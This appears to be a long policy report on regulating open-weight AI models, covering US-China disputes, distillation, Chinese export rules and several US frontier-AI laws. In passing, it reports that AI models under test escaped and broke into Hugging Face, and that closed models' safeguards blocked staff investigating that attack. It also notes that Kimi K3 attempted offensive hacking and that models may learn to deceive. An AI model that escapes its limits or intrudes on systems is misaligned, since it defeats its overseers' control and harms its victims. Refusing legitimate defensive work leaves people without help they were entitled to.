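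The government's later steps mostly concerned Chinese companies and their suppliers. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That month the US and China also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips for overseas data centers. None of these steps bars Americans from downloading, hosting or using Chinese models. On the day President Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what Washington should do about open weights themselves had received "surprisingly little attention".

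### Five targets in one dispute

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that the fight was less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. Kimi K3 made it easy to confuse the possible targets of regulation because it was at once Chinese, open, highly capable, allegedly distilled and attractive to American businesses. Other models have only some of these features. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, so a rule on open weights would not have covered it. Amazon's Ergo is open but American, so a ban on Chinese models would not apply to it.

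| Target | What a rule would forbid | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | Importing, hosting or using a model made in China, whether open or closed | Developers elsewhere who publish equally dangerous models, and the Chinese state, which can use its own |
| Openness | Publishing weights or passing them on | Closed models, and developers outside the country |
| Capability | Releasing a model that fails a safety test | Weaker models, and foreign developers who skip the test |
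| Distillation | Training a model on a rival's outputs without permission | Developers who build a dangerous model without copying anyone |
| Use by American firms | Running certain models in a business | Criminals, hobbyists and everyone abroad |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed the broadest version of the first rule in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned importing AI technology and intellectual property from China or exporting them to China. It would also have barred American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI.

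The bill did not distinguish between a model and the research behind it. An engineer in Seattle who downloaded Chinese weights might have been importing technology, and one who wrote a paper with colleagues at Alibaba would have been doing forbidden research, even if both companies meant to publish every result. American export rules have protected such open research since the 1980s. Yet the bill did not cover an American company that published a model capable of attacking a power grid. Hawley was targeting the relationship between the two countries' AI industries, and the bill's effect on open models, which some people treated as its purpose, was a side effect.

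A rule on country of origin can still have a sensible purpose. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecom equipment: a company gives the weights away, sells the services around them and ends up with customers who depend on it. That dependence is a reason to keep Chinese models out of some sensitive systems, even if they are otherwise safe.

The Chinese model family Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures quoted in Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, an investment firm, thinks most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products. A general ban on business use would therefore hit American start-ups first. Brookings compares such a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and have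 raised prices for American buyers. It also argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate.

### What the companies' letter argues

Microsoft's joint statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights will bring benefits similar to those of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. A hospital or factory could use a cheap specialized model for most tasks and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Competition would increase among model developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and companies that build applications. Customers could keep their data on their own machines and would not depend on a single supplier.

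They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a released model and cannot easily trace modified versions. They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need comparably strong models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to pay for computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

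The letter never mentions China. Its signatories defend openness in general, although the officials they were answering had threatened particular Chinese companies. A government could sanction Moonshot, subsidize American open models and still do most of what the letter asks. The word "premature" also allows for restrictions later. This vagueness may be why a company like OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed and wants a national framework for testing, could sign.

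The comparison with open-source software works better for access and competition than for safety. Programmers can fix a flaw in an open-source program and share the fix with everyone, but researchers who find that a published model can help make a weapon have no such fix to share, and the people most likely to misuse the model would not install one.

The claim about defenders has better support. After OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with closed frontier models, but the safeguards got in the way because a request full of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or an investigator. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. Uren reports that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and helped them do in hours what would usually take days,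 without sending any sensitive data to another company.

An opponent of open weights could answer that Hugging Face needed permission to use closed models more than it needed open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security firms access to their strongest hacking models, and they could extend this to more defenders. But a victim can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack, and may not want a competitor to see its logs. The episode shows that open weights can help defenders a great deal, but not whether they help attackers more.

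### What Anthropic wants instead

In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei rejects a ban outright. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He argues for regulation because of two separate fears.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This could happen whether or not the weights are open, and he notes that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model itself will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may add to this risk because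 nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither problem, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei proposes three other measures. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he believes lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips. The third is to require testing of all sufficiently capable models for biological, hacking and alignment risks before release. The testing would cover open and closed models from any country, but not the weaker models that start-ups and universities usually make. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might,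 because a biological weapon would threaten China too.

Neither text supports a ban, and both support targeted rules against the unlawful extraction of a closed model's abilities. They disagree about whether wide access favors defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favor attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it the same day. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case no single answer covers all open weights.

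They also disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the developer's model tested before anyone is hurt. Waiting for actual harm is a poor rule for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The two positions would be much closer if the signatories accepted a bad test result as demonstrated harm, but the letter doesn't address this.

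### Whether the three measures would cripple open models

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026), the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the company just wants to ban everything that makes those models good. He treats chip controls as a separate matter because they predate this fight and don't target a business model. His main complaint is about distillation. He argues that if testing catches dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation makes nobody safer and only hurts cheaper competitors. He adds that mandatory testing can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

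David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, made a broader accusation of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic used safety concerns to defend its own business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the rules he had supported either applied only to developers who spent heavily on training or exempted less capable models. He said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models".

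The accusation that Amodei is seeking regulatory capture is hard to reconcile with his opposition to a ban on Chinese models, the policy that would have helped Anthropic most. As he acknowledged, a ban would have removed the company's cheapest competitors from the American market. The tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

Masnick's point about distillation is harder to answer, but he judges the measure only by what it does against misuse. Amodei offers it mainly as an answer to his first fear, that China will overtake the United States, and testing models before release does nothing about one built in secret for an army. But as long as the best open-weight models come from China, anything that weakens Chinese developers will also make those models worse. People have little reason to accept that loss unless they share Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments.

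The cost of the paperwork for testing is probably a minor problem, since a company that can train a model near the frontier can afford to test it. The result of the test matters more. Suppose two companies submit equally capable models, both of which could help a novice make a biological weapon if they had no safeguards. The first company will keep its weights private, and its model passes because the company can show that its filters and account bans stop nearly all such requests. The second company will publish its weights, so the tester has to remove the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without those safeguards, the second model fails.

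A test that applies to both "open and closed" models can therefore work as a ban on open release above a certain level of ability. Such a ban may well be justified if the danger is real, but it would not restrict Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model. Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. The result would depend heavily on who designs the tests and sets the pass mark, and companies that sell closed models should not do either.

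The Next Web also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June, when the government's order forced the company to switch off Fable 5, it complained that others offered the same capability. The letter's signatories were now making much the same argument, that restricting a capable model only takes it away from people who obey the rules. But Amodei also uses that argument, against a ban on business use. He disagrees with the signatories about whether someone should check a model before it becomes available to everyone.

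### Why distillation is hard to outlaw

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This takes far less computing than learning the same skills from raw text. Suppose the developer of the invented 70-billion-parameter model collects answers totaling 10 billion tokens from a stronger closed model. Training on them once takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/1,500 of the compute used in the original training run, so distillation would add very little to the total counted under a rule based on compute.

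Bessent called this theft on television, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency sees Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Anthropic had already told the Senate banking committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation attack it knew of. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

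The Chinese officials were right about distillation. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones, and the signatories of the July letter describe the technique as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. Sequoia writes that Western laboratories, in turn, now use Chinese models as teachers and sources of training data. Masnick finds the complaint about distillation "rich" coming from companies that trained their models on whatever text they could get, including, in Anthropic's case, a library of pirated books.

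It is also unclear how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and now works at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. The timing makes it doubtful that Moonshot copied Fable 5 in particular, as some people suspected. Because of the government's June order, Fable 5 had been available for a total of less than three weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have used earlier models, or other methods unknown to outsiders.

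Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the purpose is to build a competitor. A lawmaker who wanted to go further would have to separate several kinds of conduct that look alike from a technical point of view:

- a company trains a small model on the answers of its own large one;
- a university group trains a model on answers that somebody else has published;
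- a bank uses a closed model's answers to train a small program that sorts its mail;
- a rival opens thousands of accounts under false names and harvests answers for months.

Nearly everyone would allow the first and object to the last. The letter's signatories condemn "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but the dispute is about what the law should forbid, so calling the efforts unlawful assumes the answer. Amodei's phrase "industrial-scale" suggests a limit on quantity. The 2025 diffusion rule shows that a numerical limit is possible, but its limit only determined which models needed an export license and did not prohibit distillation.

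Targeting the deception would be easier. A rule against false accounts, or against evading a company's block on users from certain countries, would cover the rival in the last example without affecting the university or the bank. The evidence would be in the closed company's logs. A rule on the finished model would require proof of how its developer trained it, which is hard to get from the weights. A model may also imitate another simply because the internet is full of text written by chatbots. Advocates of open models told Axios they worried that treating distillation as theft would end up restricting models whose developers had copied nothing.

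A narrow rule would have little effect on a company in Beijing that no American court can reach. The US government could still sanction the company or add it to the Entity List, but the list restricts what Americans may send to a company and does not stop them from downloading what it has published.

### Who would obey a ban

Whether a government could enforce a ban on Chinese open-weight models depends on whether it wants to stop people from having copies, companies from hosting them, or businesses from using them.

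Private copies are nearly impossible to regulate. A model with about 3 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. People could keep sharing it after Hugging Face had deleted it, as they did with Meta's first Llama model. A law against possessing the file would also raise the constitutional questions that have been unsettled since the encryption cases.

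Running such a large model is much harder than storing it. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Most people who want to use one have to rent servers, over which the government has more power. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that bad actors would have to get dangerous weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban can reach. The writer adds that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

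This is a good answer to the claim that a ban would be useless because criminals would ignore it. A would-be poisoner with no technical skill might give up if he had to find the file, rent a server abroad and set up the model himself. But a ban on hosting would do little to stop professional hackers, who can do all of that, or foreign intelligence services, which have their own servers. It would also be less effective for smaller models. If a developer fits dangerous biological knowledge into a model that runs on a laptop, no cloud company will be involved.

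Business use is the easiest to control and matters least for misuse. A bank has lawyers and auditors, and will stop using a model if the law requires it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. If a company in San Francisco fine-tunes Qwen on its own data and sells the result under another name, the product is partly American, and its customers may not know where it came from. Such cases would be common, because most new fine-tunes are based on Qwen.

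Sanctions might achieve much of what a formal ban would. Webster notes that Moonshot and Alibaba now ask outside companies that host their largest models for a share of the revenue. If the Treasury forbade payments to Moonshot, an American host would have to break either the sanctions or its agreement with Moonshot, and would probably drop the model. People who had downloaded the weights for their own use could keep using them.

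Restrictions might hurt researchers more than criminals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. A research exemption would help, provided it also covered the platforms where researchers get the weights.

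Narrower measures are still possible despite these difficulties. The government could keep Chinese models out of military systems or power plants to avoid the dependency that Sharma describes, and their operators would mostly comply. It could also ask American hosts to remove a specific model that failed a test, whatever its origin. A general ban on Chinese open weights would most affect law-abiding companies, which were not the ones causing concern.

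### What China asks of its own developers

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and in 2026 it was considering doing so. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options ranged from a light registration requirement for basic tools, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, to a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

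Xi spoke at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after the Kimi K3 announcement, and called for "open source and openness". Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks some listeners were wrong to take this as a promise to keep releasing weights. Xi also asked for security and controllability, and Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness. The Chinese term is also much looser than "open weights". According to ASPI's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the state news agency applied it to AI chip design in March, and it is vague enough for Beijing to drop open models without contradicting Xi.

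China's government published a draft on October 16 that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The strictest category would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry said it also wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Most AI technology would remain free to export.

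Under the draft, the rules for a model that contains a restricted technology would depend on how foreigners get access to it. Selling access through a website or an app would need no permission, but installing the model on a customer's servers abroad, in Brazil for example, would come under the controls. Open-source exports would get a simplified license, and anything already public through an open-source release or an academic paper would be exempt.

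The American diffusion rule of 2025 also did not restrict online access. But it let companies publish their weights without permission, while the Chinese draft appears to require registration first. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16, even though the draft was open for public comment until November 15. On October 22, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

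In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* asked whether Beijing was turning away from its long support for open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models but was not doing so. The registrations fit this reading, because a government that wanted to end open release would probably not have advertised two approvals within a week.

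Webster had considered in August what might lead Beijing to tighten controls further. He doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough, since the state already watches the internet closely and a large model needs expensive hardware. A model that could help attackers break into Chinese systems is a more likely reason. Kimi K3 apparently was not reason enough, even though American and British government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also change officials' minds, although they could respond by requiring filtered training data instead of closed weights.

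Chinese officials may also feel that they have time. If their companies are about six months behind, the Americans will probably run into any new danger first, and Beijing can block the next release after seeing what happened. That works only if the danger becomes visible in time, and American companies keep their most capable models private for a while. A Chinese model might also be the first to combine a dangerous ability with open weights. Once such a model is public, neither Beijing nor Washington can recall it, and Beijing's draft exempts anything developers have already released.

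## Laws that apply only to the largest developers

Some of the rules that Amodei defended against Sacks applied only to developers who spent heavily on training. Many American proposals since the veto of SB 1047 have likewise based their requirements on a company's revenue or spending as well as on training compute. A small developer can therefore avoid most duties even if its model is as large as a big company's.

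### The argument for regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball wrote the paper before joining the Trump administration. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

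They think training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by reasoning for longer before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Compute is also getting harder to count. If one model writes the training text for another, a regulator has to decide whether to count the operations spent on writing it. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, the regulator has to decide whether to count the operations that were lost. Two states might decide differently, so a model could be covered in only one of them.

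A law could instead cover any company whose models have certain dangerous abilities. But companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, because finding one would bring the company under the law.

Some dangers come from an AI developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also own one model that acts skillfully and autonomously but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a great deal about them. The two could be fairly safe separately but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore compare AI developers to banks, many of which face rules that depend on their size. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

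They are even more critical of rules on how AI is used. Texas considered a bill in 2025 that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans and other services. They think an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm chose who saw the ad. They also point out that a user can't detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

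### Small firms with dangerous models, and large firms with harmless ones

A firm that spends far less than $1 billion may still build something dangerous, as Newsom warned in his veto of SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although the experiments leading up to it apparently cost much more. Caputo (2025) notes that governments could concentrate on a few large companies because progress came from ever larger training runs, which regulators could track. If progress now comes from elsewhere, that strategy is much less effective. Cheap new methods would undermine the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan favor, just as they undermine a compute threshold.

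The best reply is that the firms that spend the most will usually encounter new dangers first. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, for now, is to help the public and officials understand the risks, and monitoring these firms would do that. It would also give some warning of what smaller firms will be able to build a few months later, but it would not give the government any power over those smaller firms once they build it.

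Laws that apply only to the largest developers would work better if regulators could extend them to smaller ones when needed. The European Commission can already designate a model below its compute threshold as posing systemic risk. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

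These laws could also cover too much, so that a large company needs lawyers for harmless work. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly avoid this by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, so an insurer that builds software to sort claims would not be covered. Most actual proposals require a very large model as well as a large budget, so a big company can release a small translation model without extra duties. But this brings back the compute threshold and its gaps. A company could run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system, and each might fall below the threshold.

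### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. According to CSIS, both apply to developers that have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and had at least $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. In California, developers with models above that compute threshold but less revenue have lighter duties. They must mainly publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents.

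The large developers must write and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also protect their weights from theft and report serious incidents. California normally allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours, but both require it within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California's SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, while New York removed similar protections from its bill.

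These laws require much less than SB 1047 did. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills it studied. California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluations, but decided only to make developers disclose whether they had used any. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluations in a bill it approved in 2026.

Neither threshold depends on whether a developer publishes its weights. An open-weight developer above both thresholds has to do the same paperwork as a closed one, and can finish nearly all of it before release. This removes the worst fears about SB 1047, although a plaintiff could still use a published risk assessment against a developer in an ordinary negligence case.

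Universities fall outside these laws because they do not train models of that size. The revenue test alone would not exempt them all, since it counts gross revenue, and a big research university can take in billions of dollars from tuition, grants and hospitals. The version of RAISE that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 also exempted accredited universities for academic research. Such an exemption would matter if a public cluster were large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

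By CSIS's count, Epoch AI's database contained only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because many developers no longer publish enough information for a good estimate. The companies know their own figures, so the laws can still bind them.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and RAISE is due to follow on January 1, 2027. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with such laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and one of the federal bills would replace the central parts of both SB 53 and RAISE.

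### Three federal proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for a federal law (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator publish a review of it.

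Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers lawmakers several options. A government agency could fine a company, bar it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation, or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could allow these remedies only for listed violations or only through a court.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July that turns part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels, and each includes the duties of the one before:

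| Level | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
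| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Let a licensed organization judge, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are good enough |

The FRONTIER Act's two upper levels require both revenue and spending. A laboratory could spend $3 billion of its investors' money on an open-weight model, earn almost nothing, and stay at the lowest level. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, because it requires only one of the two. The Act also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not use this power to cover a small firm that turned out to be dangerous.

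The bill deals with internal use better than the European law does. A very large developer's assessments must cover risks from models it uses only internally, so the July break-ins by models under test would have been hard to leave out. The bill also has a sensible rule on marginal risk. Information from a model does not count as a catastrophic risk if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. Developers therefore can't justify one open-weight release by pointing to an earlier one, as they could under a test that compared each model with the best one already available.

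Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or Secure AI Act, would cover any model, whoever develops it, that performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, or that "could be modified" to do so. A new board of officials and outside experts would design the tests. At least 21 days before release, the provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights. The provider would also have to register the model before release, but the bill sets no minimum period between the two.

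This closes the gap for small firms, but a developer may have to run difficult tests just to learn whether the law applies. The Center for Data Innovation also favors a definition based on capabilities, which CAISI would develop with industry, because fixed figures go out of date and different laws may diverge. It might work best to combine a low compute threshold, which would spare nearly all developers the tests, with a capability test for models above it.

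### Four developers under the same rules

Suppose four developers are each about to release a model. The university from the European example trained its 7-billion-parameter model with 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 600 times less than 10²⁶. The other three developers, a start-up and two large companies, each used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that is good enough at hacking to meet Warner's test. The start-up has $30 million in revenue and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. The two large companies each earn and spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

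| Developer | SB 53 and RAISE, main duties | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, open weights | None | None | None | None, if the model is harmless |
| Start-up, open weights | None, because its revenue is too low | None, because its revenue and spending are too low | A public report and incident reports | NSA access and registration |
| Large company, open weights | All | All | All three levels | NSA access and registration |
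| Large company, closed model | All | All | All three levels | NSA access and registration |

The start-up's release best tests the idea of regulating companies, because its model is as dangerous as the large companies' models. Yet only Warner's bill would require anyone outside the start-up to examine the model before its release. Lawmakers who want to protect small open-weight developers have to accept this gap or add a test for dangerous abilities.

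The FRONTIER Act might cover the university if it fine-tunes somebody else's model. The bill counts both "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning by the developer toward a model's compute. Suppose the university downloads the start-up's model and spends $240 on fine-tuning. On a literal reading, the result is a frontier model, because the original run took more than 10²⁶ operations. The university would then have to file a report if it published its version. The better reading is probably that a developer counts only the training it has done itself, since the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model. But the bill has no minimum for fine-tuning, whereas SB 1047 set one of $10 million and the EU guidelines set one at a third of the original compute. A similar minimum in the FRONTIER Act would keep thousands of hobbyists from worrying needlessly about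 whether it covers them.

### Duties that assume control after release

The two large companies have identical entries in the table, but their positions differ once the models are released. Both can write a safety framework, test the model, hire an auditor, guard the weights until release and give the NSA a copy. The FRONTIER Act allows for open release by requiring cybersecurity only for "nonpublic" weights. A company that first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights may have to reassess the risks and issue a new report.

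Both companies can report incidents, but the government learns much less from these reports when the model is open. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. The company with the closed model may see an attack in its own logs, while the open-weight company may learn of it from the news.

Other duties fit open weights badly. If a provider breaks the Secure AI Act's access rule, it has seven days to give the NSA access and show that it has withdrawn the model. An open-weight developer can delete its own download page but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, so the seven-day period makes sense only for a closed model. The fine, at least $100,000 a day, applies while a model "controlled by that person" remains available. The developer could argue that it no longer controls the copies, and the fine might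 then stop even though the danger had become permanent.

Anthropic's option of restricting models already in use has the same limit. Under its framework, an agency could also act if a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". An open-weight company can't cite filters and account bans as safeguards the way a closed company can.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them, so the power would be much weaker once the model's weights were published.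 A stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone would not be bound, though a website that kept hosting them at the developer's request might be.

Publishing weights may be protected speech, so the procedure matters too. A first order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. No court could review the order until the Secretary had made it final, except on constitutional questions. This procedure is better than the one in the encryption rules, which set no deadline for some decisions, but slower than Judge Fletcher would have wanted.

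### Voluntary review and the White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to design classified tests of hacking ability. The head of the NSA uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

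The order does not distinguish open weights from closed ones. An open-weight developer can take part, but early access for trusted partners gives less lasting protection if everyone will have the weights a month later.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to stop access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So in practice, a company could decline the review and still have its release stopped. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". The companies and the government agreed on a voluntary framework in early August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials had not published it, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Warner and four other Democratic senators called the oversight unpredictable and opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration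 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September, ARI (2026) released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish the framework.

Secret criteria are particularly hard on a small open-weight developer. A large company can call the White House, but a start-up can't tell whether its model will cause trouble. The FRONTIER Act would help by making emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and by requiring written reasons for each final order.

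On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, a plan that *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves".

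The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

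An auditor under the accord who finds a serious problem can embarrass the company but has no legal power, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier refer violations to the attorney general. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it. Amazon, which published the best American open-weight model in December, has not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

### Whether approval queues would slow American firms

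David Sacks's phrase "DMV for AI" suggests companies waiting in line at a government office while their Chinese competitors release whatever they like. The objection is serious because a small agency with too few experts could easily delay a release by two months. That would use up much of the lead when the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed models.

Most of these laws don't make companies wait for government approval. SB 53 and RAISE mainly require them to publish documents and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act makes large developers register, but they only have to file a statement and pay a fee. Warner's bill comes closest to what Sacks fears. Yet the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill would not require government approval for a release. After 21 days a company could go ahead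 even if the NSA hadn't finished its tests, and it could ignore the NSA's advice. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

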